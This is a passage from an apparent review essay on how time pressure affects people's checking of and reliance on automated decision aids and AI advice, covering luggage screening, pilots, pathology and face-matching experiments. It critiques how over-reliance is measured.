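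Lijo points out the same ambiguity in an experiment with business consultants. Some used an AI model on a task that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly, and they worked faster but were wrong more often than consultants without the model. One would expect this from people who trusted the model too much, but also from people who judged it correctly and had little to lose from a mistake in an experiment. He suggests varying the stakes or telling participants how often the model is wrong.

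For an operator with an aid, an experimenter could set both the loss and the cost of a reading. With an aid that is wrong one time in ten and a check of four readings that reveals an error only when complete, the cost norm gives these answers:

| Cost of each reading | Wrong diagnosis costs 100 points | Wrong diagnosis costs 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | check (costs 8, saves 10) | check (costs 8, saves 20) |
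| 3 points | accept unchecked (costs 12, saves 10) | check (costs 12, saves 20) |

If each reading takes 3 points off a participant's score, skipping the check is justified when a mistake takes off 100 points but not when it takes off 200. A participant who knows these numbers and skips the check in both cases is checking too little by this norm. The experimenter should deduct points for readings instead of imposing a deadline, so that participants skip readings by choice and not because they ran out of time.

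Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, and it switched between checking and not checking near the point where the costs broke even. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The costs were the same, so the false belief about the error rate must have caused the difference. The result is not direct evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges, but the method would also work with human operators.

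Human operators in such an experiment would have their own stakes in the outcome. Mosier and her colleagues found in 1998 that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used automation checked its functioning more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may raise the loss a pilot expects from a mistake, which would make more checking worthwhile. A simulator may lower that expected loss, because a wrong diagnosis there can't hurt anyone. A pilot who checks too little by an airline's standards may therefore be checking the right amount for a simulation, and may check more carefully in the air.

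Some evidence suggests that experienced pilots adjust well to the time they have. In *Time-Stressed Decision-Making in the Cockpit*, Freeman, Cohen and Thompson had 41 airline pilots fly scenarios in which they had to decide whether and when to divert to another airport. The most experienced pilots responded most to the time available, diverting relatively early when time was short and later or not at all when there was plenty. More experienced pilots also made more effort to fill gaps in their information and test their assumptions. Pilots who had merely become careless with experience would not be expected to do either. However, the pilots in this study were deciding whether to divert, not whether to believe a decision aid.

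## Time pressure in luggage screening and target detection

The experiments with pilots and mission planners did not establish how well the participants would have done by accepting whatever the automation gave them. This is easy to work out in luggage screening, because each X-ray image either contains a weapon or doesn't, the aid gives a verdict on each image, and the experimenter decides beforehand how many verdicts are right. Researchers can then compare the team's score, achieved by the operator and aid together, with what each would score alone. An operator can match the aid's score by following every verdict without looking at the images.

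Suppose an aid is right about 95 images in 100, and an operator using it is right about 91. Overruling a wrong verdict adds a correct answer and overruling a right one removes a correct answer, so the operator must have overruled four more right verdicts than wrong ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the operator relied on the aid too little, whereas the usual concern about complacency is that operators rely on an aid too much.

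### Why depending more can raise accuracy

Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *h* the operator's accuracy alone, and *d* the share of images on which the operator follows the aid without checking. If the operator is no better than chance at choosing which verdicts to follow, the team's accuracy is

*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *h*.

Relying more on the aid raises the team's accuracy whenever the aid is more accurate than the operator. Suppose an operator with plenty of time would be right on 85 percent of images alone, and follows a 95 percent accurate aid on half of them. The team scores 90 percent. Under time pressure, the operator alone would be right on only 70 percent, but now follows the aid on 90 percent of images, and the team scores 92.5 percent. If the operator had still followed the aid on only half the images, the team would have scored 82.5 percent.

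The hurried operator in this example checks less and is worse at the task, yet makes fewer mistakes. This operator is complacent by a standard that requires a search of every bag, but it is hard to object under the cost norm, because the abandoned checks were making the result worse even before counting the time they took. With an aid that is right only 60 percent of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower the hurried team's accuracy from 65 to 61 percent. We therefore cannot treat an increase in dependence as evidence of complacency without knowing how good the aid is and how good the operator would be without it.

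The formula underestimates operators because it assumes that they overrule the aid without regard to what they saw. A screener who has seen a gun should overrule a verdict of "no threat" however reliable the aid is. Failing to see a gun is much weaker evidence that the bag is safe, particularly after a short search. An operator who takes this difference into account can make the team more accurate than the aid alone.

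How much more accurate depends on sensitivity, a measure of how well someone separates bags with weapons from bags without them, regardless of how readily he or she says "threat". A person who guesses has a sensitivity of 0. One with a sensitivity of 2, who errs equally often in both directions, is right about 84 percent of the time. If two independent observers have sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best possible combination of their evidence has a sensitivity of

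√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

An operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and an aid with a sensitivity of 2.6 could thus reach about 3.3 together, or 95 percent accuracy, compared with 84 and 90 percent alone. This would require the aid to show the operator how strong its evidence was, but most of the aids in these experiments give only a verdict. Real teams do poorly even by more modest standards. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* compared people's results with several statistical models of joint decisions and confirmed earlier findings that people use aids less well than they could.

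### Hurried operators with a reliable aid

The psychologist Stephen Rice and his colleagues proposed that time pressure might reduce this waste. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) gave participants a simulated search for targets from an unmanned aircraft, with an aid that advised them on each decision, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants who had less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations depended on it more. This improved the team's performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable, as the formula would predict.

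Another experiment, published by Rice and David Keller in 2009, compared a person and an aid working together with the aid alone. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) reports that participants with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's advice and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried participants tended to follow the advice and did as well as the aid or better. Hurried participants who did better than the aid must have overruled more wrong verdicts than right ones, so they were still using their own judgement well on some images.

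It may seem odd that people with time to think would throw away good advice. Research without any automation suggests one reason. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) had people predict which of two outcomes would follow a cue. In one comparison, time pressure made them predict the more likely outcome more often, and their results improved. An unhurried operator who knows that an aid is wrong one time in 20 may similarly try to pick out the bad verdict. If the operator overrules one verdict in 20 but cannot tell which ones are wrong, the team's accuracy is

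0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905,

or 90.5 percent, compared with 95 percent for someone who doesn't try. Rice and Trafimow, in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012), make a related claim, that people under time pressure can do better because they apply a simple rule more consistently.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, tested whether people who follow an aid under time pressure go back to overruling it when the pressure ends, as they should if lack of time is their only reason for following it. The study gave 72 students an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Each student did two sessions and was hurried in both, in neither, in only the first or in only the second. Students who were hurried in the first session did equally well in the second whether or not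 they were hurried again. They had found that following the aid worked well, and they kept following it when they had time to overrule it.

This is good news only while the aid remains accurate. If a 95 percent accurate aid fell to 60 percent, for example because smugglers began to use a kind of weapon it did not recognise, a habit of following it would do a great deal of damage. The students' aid was equally reliable in both sessions, so the experiment can't show how quickly they would have noticed a drop in accuracy. By the end, they might have been too complacent to notice such a change, even if their reliance on the aid was justified by its actual accuracy.

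Rice and colleagues suggested in 2009 that time pressure might eliminate the problem of people depending too little on highly reliable aids. But time pressure also makes people worse at the task, and so less able to catch the aid's mistakes. Catching those mistakes is the main reason employers keep a person in the team, because if operators should follow every verdict, an employer could get the same result without them.

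Tunstall and Rice varied both time pressure and how difficult the target was to find. Following the aid under time pressure helped less with easy targets than with difficult ones, and they concluded that the strategy is only beneficial when the target is hard to find. People can often find an easy target even when hurried, so *h* stays close to *a* and the aid can add little. A year later, Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) again described the benefits as limited in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*.

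### Luggage screening in 4.5 seconds

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (online 2020, print 2022), Dietrich Manzey, whose group ran the AutoCAMS experiments, and Tobias Rieger had participants screen X-ray images of luggage without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. Every participant worked under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per image. In one experiment, the aid gave its verdict before participants inspected the image. In the other, it gave its verdict after they inspected the image but before they made their final decision.

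When the aid gave its verdict before the inspection, time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had the aid. When the verdict came after the inspection, time pressure reduced performance only for people who worked without the aid. Hurried people who have already looked at the bag know how incomplete their search was, so they may be more willing to accept a correction. This explanation is a guess, and the two timings were tested in separate experiments, but the comparison suggests that designers could make an aid more useful to hurried operators by delaying its advice.

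Time pressure did not improve the team's performance in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid. The teams mostly did worse than the aid alone, so in those cases participants had overruled the aid more often when it was right than when it was wrong. On this evidence, participants under time pressure did not rely too much on the reliable aid.

### Uncovering the bag with a mouse

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag image participants searched, which their decisions alone would not show. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small window, about 6 percent of the image's area, and could see only what was inside it. The program recorded what share of the image they uncovered before deciding.

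The analysis covered 45 people without screening experience, of whom 21 had five seconds per bag and 24 had ten. Each screened 240 bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. For half of the bags, they had an aid that displayed a red or green circle before the image appeared and a frame in the same colour around the image. In each block of 60 bags with the aid, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so it was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers made false alarms more common than misses because designers of real safety systems do the same.

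The uncovered area, like a verification score, is easiest to interpret when there is no weapon, because someone who finds a weapon early can stop searching. Participants uncovered 47 percent of the image on average when there was no weapon and 27 percent when there was one. The bags did not fill the whole image, so participants may have checked a larger share of each harmless bag than the 47 percent suggests.

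Time pressure shortened the search mainly in harmless bags. With ten seconds, participants uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of a harmless bag than of one with a weapon, and with five seconds the difference was 16.8 points. They also searched faster when they had less time, uncovering 14.7 percent of the image per second instead of 11.3. Searching less and searching faster are both common ways to cope with a deadline.

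Response times help to explain this pattern. Unhurried participants took about 3 seconds to find a weapon and about 6.5 seconds to decide correctly that a bag was harmless. A five-second limit therefore gives most successful searches time to finish but interrupts those that have found nothing yet, including some where the bag contains a weapon in a place the person has not reached. Overall accuracy was 83.7 percent in the hurried group and 90.4 percent in the unhurried group, and the drop was larger for bags with weapons (9.4 points) than for harmless ones (4 points).

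Rieger and colleagues also found that hurried participants needed more evidence before saying that a bag contained a weapon. This could be a real change in how they made decisions, but part of it may come from unfinished searches, because the researchers had told participants that running out of time counted as answering "no weapon".

Participants under time pressure seem to have searched the most likely places first. Seventy percent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, which participants could learn from experience. Those with five seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while those with ten seconds did equally well wherever it was. This search order follows the cost norm, although a smuggler who knew about the habit could exploit it.

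### No sign of greater dependence

Participants classified 88.3 percent of bags correctly without the aid and 86.3 percent with it, so the aid did not help. Accuracy fell only on harmless bags, from about 87 to 83 percent, evidently because participants followed some of the aid's false alarms. They detected about 90 percent of the weapons with or without the aid. With the aid, they also uncovered less of a harmless bag before deciding.

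If time pressure made people depend on the aid more, the aid should have affected the hurried group differently from the unhurried one. Rieger and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind in accuracy, sensitivity, response time or the amount of searching, although time pressure and the aid each shortened the search of harmless bags.

With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction. The researchers also excluded three people, all from the hurried group, who in the second half of the session either did not respond at all or decided without uncovering any of the image. Someone who decides without looking may have given up or may be following the aid completely. If any of the three were following the aid, the analysis left out the clearest cases of what it was meant to find. Another participant, whom the researchers kept in most of the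 analyses, never searched a harmless bag when the aid was available.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the same method of uncovering an image, this time with a highly reliable aid and letters hidden in a simulated medical picture. Time pressure reduced people's detection sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. Both time pressure and the aid made people search less, and the researchers concluded that people followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly.

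Yet these teams, too, were less sensitive than the aid alone, however much time they had. If the participants had followed every recommendation, they would have matched it. They seem to have searched too little to judge the aid's advice well, and then overruled it anyway. Such a person would count as complacent on a measure of verification but too sceptical on a measure of dependence. In this task, participants might have done better by either looking more carefully or never overruling the aid.

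### Explaining the conflict with Rice

Rieger and colleagues offer three reasons why they did not find the benefits that Rice and colleagues reported: the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, the aids in those studies were more reliable, and the luggage task was fairly easy. The formula for a team's accuracy shows how these factors would combine. The first two rows below use invented figures. For the operator's accuracy alone, the last two use rounded averages from the mouse experiment, although those averages include bags screened with the aid.

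| Situation | Operator alone | Aid alone | Follows half the verdicts | Follows nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets, very little time | 70% | 95% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Easy targets, very little time | 94% | 95% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Luggage, 5 seconds | 84% | 85% | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| Luggage, 10 seconds | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 85.5% |

When targets are hard to detect and time is very short, following the aid more closely adds ten points. In the luggage task, it adds less than half a point with five seconds, too small a gain for an experiment with 45 people to detect, and makes the result worse with ten seconds. Rieger and colleagues reasonably say that it was functional for their participants not to depend on the aid too much.

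Reliability cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2020 luggage experiments and the medical search, people had a highly reliable aid, yet time pressure did not improve their teams' performance. Stronger time pressure is a more promising explanation. In 4.5 or 5 seconds, a person can still search much of a bag and form an opinion, which leads people to overrule an aid. With much less time, they may not form an opinion at all.

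Time limits are also hard to compare between studies. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes that some researchers set one limit for everybody, as Rieger and colleagues did, while others base it on how fast each person works without one. Under a common limit, a quick person may feel no pressure while a slow one can't finish. To settle the disagreement with Rice, an experimenter could set limits at, say, a quarter, half and all of each person's usual time, and test each limit with easy and hard targets and with good and poor aids.

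In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019), sixty people looked for knives in images of bags shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. One kind of aid told them to stop the bag or let it pass, and another marked a place in the image. When the aids were right 90 percent of the time, both improved sensitivity, and the one that marked a place improved it more. When they were right only 60 percent of the time, the benefit disappeared. Liechty suggests that people may have been able to check the marked area. If so, this aid made checking easier, so hurried people had less need to choose between searching the bag and trusting the aid.

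### Which mistakes matter

So far all mistakes have counted equally, but a missed gun may get onto an aircraft, while a false alarm only means that someone has to open a bag. The aid in the mouse experiment was right 22 of the 23 times it displayed green, but only 29 of the 37 times it displayed red. A hurried screener who can correctly judge 84 percent of bags, with or without weapons, could deal with a block of 60 bags, 30 of them with weapons, in four ways.

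| Strategy | Correct | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every verdict | 51 | 1 | 8 |
| Ignore the aid and search every bag | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept green, search after red | 53 | 6 | 1 |
| Accept red, search after green | 48 | 0 | 12 |

Accepting green verdicts and searching only the bags marked red gives the most correct answers, but it also misses the most weapons, because the screener sometimes fails to find a weapon that the aid has detected and lets the bag through. If a missed weapon counts as ten unnecessary bag searches, the best strategy is to stop every bag marked red and search those marked green, even though this gives the fewest correct answers. A researcher who judged these screeners by accuracy would therefore rank them almost in reverse order.

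Rieger and colleagues recommend that airports train screeners to always take time for a complete search, even when they feel hurried. This makes sense where a missed weapon is very serious and the screener can let the queue wait. But half of the bags in the experiment contained a weapon, and weapons are rare at a real checkpoint. If one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon and the aid made errors at the same rates, only about one green verdict in 22,000 would be wrong, compared with one in 23 in the laboratory. A screener who skipped the search after a green verdict would then take a much smaller risk with each bag. An airport would have to decide whether a missed weapon is serious enough to justify thousands of searches that find nothing.

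## Time pressure and AI advice in pathology and face matching

A luggage screener who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake without an aid. To find out how often the advice causes the mistake, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone. In several recent experiments, people therefore answer once without advice and once with it. If someone is right at first and wrong after seeing wrong advice, the researchers count the change as over-reliance. "Reliance" here means following any AI advice, which is broader than Meyer's use of the word for trusting an aid when it gives no warning.

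### Estimating tumour cells against a countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25 percent. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

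Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

Without the AI, the experts' estimates missed the true percentage by 13.6 points on average when they had plenty of time and by 15.3 points with the countdown. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2 points. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but some of it may have come from practice, because everyone did the round without the AI first. The countdown also seemed to increase errors less when the experts had the AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.46).

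To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the 25 percent line as the truth. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts started on the opposite side of the line from the AI and then switched to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7 percent of the 560.

In these cases, the AI reduced the average error but did slightly more harm than good at the laboratory's cutoff. This can happen because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it crosses the cutoff. An expert who moves from 40 to 55 percent when the truth is 60 removes 15 points of error without crossing it. One who moves from 30 to 23 percent when the truth is 27 adds only one point of error, but the laboratory may now reject a usable sample. With so few cases, the excess of nine harmful changes could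 easily be due to chance.

The 7 percent figure is also a poor measure of how well experts resist wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. Suppose the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, and the experts were right about three-quarters of those at first. They would then have had 84 chances to abandon a correct answer, and 38 changes would be a rate of 45 percent.

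The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who estimates 27 percent one week may estimate 23 percent two weeks later without any advice. If the AI also happened to predict less than 25 percent, the change would count as automation bias. A second group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how many such changes to expect.

There were 19 harmful changes among the 280 estimates made under the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it. But counts this small are compatible with a true rate under time pressure anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

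The evidence for greater severity is weak too. The researchers did not test the difference for significance, because the few remaining cases did not suit their usual tests. A rough calculation from the spread of the errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger under time pressure. Even this calculation treats the 38 cases as independent, although some probably came from the same expert or image.

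### How much weight the experts gave the AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment for anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have seen to pull their own estimates towards it. Studies of advice usually measure this pull with the weight of advice,

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. If an expert first estimates 20 percent, sees a prediction of 40 and settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

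If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their estimates is better than either alone, so giving the AI a weight near one half is not necessarily a bias. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, which is too little in such cases. The expert should give the AI more than half the weight if the AI is more accurate, and less than half if the expert is.

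The researchers used a version of the measure that always stays between 0 and 1:

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

This version of the reliance score averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a significant difference (*p* = 0.017). It does not account for the direction of a change. An expert who goes from 30 to 20 percent after seeing a prediction of 40 has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.33. An expert who pays no attention to the AI scores 0 only by giving exactly the same estimate two weeks later. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the score could rise under time pressure even if nobody relied on the AI more.

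Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to find the weights on the experts' first estimates and the AI's predictions that best reproduce the experts' final estimates.

| Estimates included | Weight on expert's first estimate | Weight on AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
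| AI further from the truth than the expert's first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

They interpret the weight given to the AI's advice as anchoring that grew under time pressure and persisted when the advice was poor. They did not test whether the increase from 0.41 to 0.48 was significant.

A more basic problem with this interpretation is that the regression can give weight to the AI's prediction even if the experts ignored it. Suppose they did, and that their first estimates, their second estimates and the AI's predictions all had independent errors of similar size. If the true values varied between images by much more than these errors, the regression would give the first estimate and the AI's prediction nearly equal weights, each a little under one half, because both predict the truth, and therefore the second estimate, equally well. The experts' first estimates were less accurate under the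 countdown, so weight would shift to the AI's prediction without any change in how the experts used it.

Experts probably repeat some of their own errors, which would raise the weight on the first estimate. Some of the 0.44 is therefore likely to be real influence from the AI. To find out how much, the researchers would again need a group that estimated twice without the AI.

The same uncertainty affects the findings about individual experts. The reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, so experts with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five. This might mean that experienced pathologists trust their own judgement more, or that they are more consistent and so change their estimates less. Only two of the 28 experts had fewer than five years of experience. If experienced experts rely on the AI less, they will also reject more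 of its good advice, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

Experts who were more confident in the round without the AI relied on it slightly less, though this result was of borderline significance. In the round with the AI, more confident experts relied on it more. Perhaps they examined its prediction less critically, but agreeing with the AI may just as plausibly have made them confident.

### Matching faces seen for two, five or ten seconds

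Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, avoided the two-week gap by asking for both answers in quick succession. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person, as border officers must judge when they check a passport. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. They had been told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

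The system's verdict raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, and the improvement was significantly larger with two seconds than with ten. Even with ten seconds, participants using the system reached only 79.8 percent, far below the 92.3 percent they would have reached by accepting every verdict. As in luggage screening, people relied too little on an accurate aid, so they did worse with it than the aid would have done alone.

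Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of pairs after two seconds of viewing, 17.0 percent after five and 14.8 percent after ten. Hua and colleagues interpret this as increased reliance, but they also note that weaker first answers left more room for changes. Their averages imply that participants were initially wrong about 37.2 percent of pairs with two seconds and 32.4 percent with ten. Initial mistakes were thus about 15 percent more common with two seconds than with ten, and changes about 20 percent more common. Most of the additional changes would be expected even if participants treated the system's verdicts the same way, because they had more mistakes to correct.

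More switching is a problem only if people also abandon more correct answers when the system is wrong. Among the pairs that the system misjudged, accuracy fell by 44.4 percent when participants had two seconds, 45.3 percent when they had five and 31.1 percent when they had ten. These falls are relative, so if half the participants were right at first, a fall of 44.4 percent would leave about 28 percent of all participants right.

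People with ten seconds seemed to hold on to their correct answers better, but the difference between the time limits was not significant (*p* = 0.29). The experiment therefore does not establish whether time pressure made people accept more of the system's errors. The system made only two errors under each time limit, so a participant's accuracy on them could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. To give each participant 20 errors per time limit with an equally accurate system, the researchers would need 260 pairs for each limit, ten times as many as they used.

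The significance test compared falls in percentage points rather than relative falls. Suppose 40 percent of first answers were right with two seconds and 50 percent with ten. Relative falls of 44.4 and 31.1 percent would then be about 18 and 16 points, which are nearly the same, even though people with two seconds would have given up a noticeably larger share of their correct answers. That share is closer to what most people mean by over-reliance, and a larger study should test it directly.

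Hua and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment with easier faces. The results followed the same pattern but were not significant, perhaps because participants did so well alone that the system could add little. Together, the two experiments provide moderate evidence that hurried people gain more from an accurate system, and weak evidence about what happens when the system is wrong.

Participants seem to have decided whether to switch to the system's answer by how sure they were of their own, with little sense of when the system was mistaken. When the system was right, they switched in 30 percent of the cases in which they had been guessing, 16 percent of those in which they had felt their answer was probably right and 7 percent of those in which they had felt sure. When the system was wrong, the figures were almost identical, at 33, 15 and 7 percent. Relying on their confidence was sensible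 because their confident answers were more accurate, unlike those of the airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment.

Calling these participants complacent would be misleading, because the photographs disappeared before the system's verdict came up and the participants could not check them again. They could only weigh their memory of two faces against a system they knew to be right more than nine times in ten. At a real border, an officer can look again at the passport and the traveller, and time pressure may affect whether the officer does so.

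### Advice before or after the user's own answer

Asking people to answer before they see advice may change how they use it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw an AI's recommendation alongside the problem with people who saw it only after answering alone. Participants played doctors to sick aliens and used a list of rules to choose among five medicines based on each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, and an acceptable but inferior one scored half a point. The AI gave a short reason for each recommendation, which was the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

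Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of inferior and wrong AI recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. They created time pressure with a session clock and a 60-second countdown for each alien, though participants could continue after the countdown ended.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without the timers. Over-reliance on advice shown before the answer was 51 percent without time pressure and 56 percent with it, not a significant difference. But people who had already worked with the timers kept much of their speed after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Rice and colleagues' students similarly kept a habit after their hurried session.

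The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 people to work either with or without timers for the whole 20 minutes.

| Advice | Time pressure | Average score per alien | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the answer | no | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before the answer | yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After the answer | no | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
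| After the answer | yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

This time, over-reliance rose significantly under time pressure, from 41 to 59 percent (*p* = 0.008), among people who saw the advice before answering. It rose less among people who had to answer first, and their over-reliance under time pressure was significantly lower.

Part of the rise may be coincidence, because someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have made the mistake independently. The scores of people without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under time pressure, so hurried people made more mistakes. A natural mistake in this task is to stop at the first medicine that works, which would often be the inferior one that the AI recommended. The researchers could estimate this effect by counting how often people without advice chose the medicine that the AI would have recommended. Coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole rise,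 though, since people who answered first were under the same kind of time pressure and agreed with bad advice less often.

Whether the hurried participants relied on the AI too much depends on how harmful their mistakes are. At the average speeds in the table, someone shown the advice before answering would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without time pressure and score 12 points. With time pressure, they would treat about 29 and score nearly 22, but the points lost to poor prescriptions would also double, from just under 4 to just under 8. Hurrying is therefore the better strategy unless a lost point does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a gained point does good. With real patients, it might well. But the participants in this online experiment had been told to treat as many aliens as possible, so it could be reasonable for them to accept more bad advice in order to work faster.

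Some people relied on the AI much more than others, and the difference persisted. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half, and a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without time pressure. The researchers suggest that over-reliance may be a stable individual trait.

Twenty minutes is a short time to establish a trait. Someone who finds logic puzzles hard will repeat the AI's mistakes in both halves of a session, whatever they think of AI. In the first experiment, among people who started without timers, reliance in the first five minutes did not predict reliance in the rest of the session. This does not fit a stable trait, although the comparison included only 41 people. A personality questionnaire did not significantly predict reliance either. To show that over-reliance is a stable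 trait, a researcher would have to test the same people on another day and with a different task.

Even so, a difference that lasts only one session could help a designer. In an exploratory analysis of hurried participants, the more reliant group scored about 70 percent on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 55 percent when they saw it immediately. The less reliant group did equally well either way and was faster with immediate advice. An aid could therefore require a first answer only on hard problems, and only from people who have been following its advice too readily.

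### What a change of answer cannot show

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Ten studies judged only the final answer and counted it as over-reliance whenever a person ended up with the same wrong answer as the AI. Another ten used two measures that also consider the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people correct their own mistake when the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. The remaining two studies asked whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse, much like the comparison of 29 corrected and 38 abandoned answers in the pathology experiment.

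The pair of measures is a clear improvement because it distinguishes between people who can tell good advice from bad and people who merely agree a lot. Under any rule that ignores the quality of the advice, the two scores add up to 100 percent. Someone who follows every verdict scores 100 percent on AI reliance and 0 percent on self-reliance, and someone who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the AI scores 50 percent on both. From the counts that Hua and colleagues report, their participants scored roughly 49 percent on AI reliance and 60 percent on self-reliance, a total of 109 percent, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling when to switch.

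But these measures use only the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the truth. Suppose four pathologists each estimate 30 percent at first, see an AI prediction of 20 percent and then answer 22 percent, when the truth is 28 percent. The first moves most of the way to the prediction without looking at the image again. The second zooms in and counts the cells but miscounts. The third counts correctly but defers to the AI. The fourth never reads the prediction and happens to estimate differently the second time. All four moved from roughly the right answer towards the wrong advice, so they get the same score. Only the first is complacent in the sense of checking too little, and each would need a different remedy.

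Complacency is even harder to detect when the advice is right. A person who accepts every verdict of the face recognition system without looking at the photographs would judge 72 of the 78 pairs correctly. A person who studies every pair, catches two of the system's six errors and wrongly overrules three of its correct verdicts would judge 71 correctly. The person who never looks therefore appears, from the final answers, to rely on the system slightly better. The difference in their checking would show up only when the system makes errors, which become rarer as systems improve. A verification score avoids this problem because researchers can calculate it for every correct diagnosis.

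Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also lead researchers to underestimate how complacent they are in ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review asked for this first answer, and researchers cannot calculate either of the paired measures without it. Yet Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people over-relied less when they had to answer first. Many real aids display their advice immediately, and someone who accepts it may never form their own opinion. Asking for a first answer therefore makes people do some of the work that a complacent operator would skip.

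Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often try to make people engage more with AI advice but barely measure whether they do. Some experiments measure outcomes even further removed from whether people check the advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, expected a four-second limit to make military cadets and officers over-rely on an AI in a drone simulation. They reported how often participants attacked and how responsible participants felt, but not how often participants followed wrong advice.

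Researchers could easily add a record of checking to these experiments. In the face-matching task, for example, participants could reopen the photographs after seeing the system's verdict, with a time limit for the whole series instead of each pair. If hurried participants reopened fewer photographs and abandoned more correct answers, too little checking would be a plausible cause. If they reopened as many photographs but still abandoned more correct answers, time pressure would more likely have changed how well they compared the faces or how much weight they gave the system's verdict.

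## How the arrangement of information affects checking

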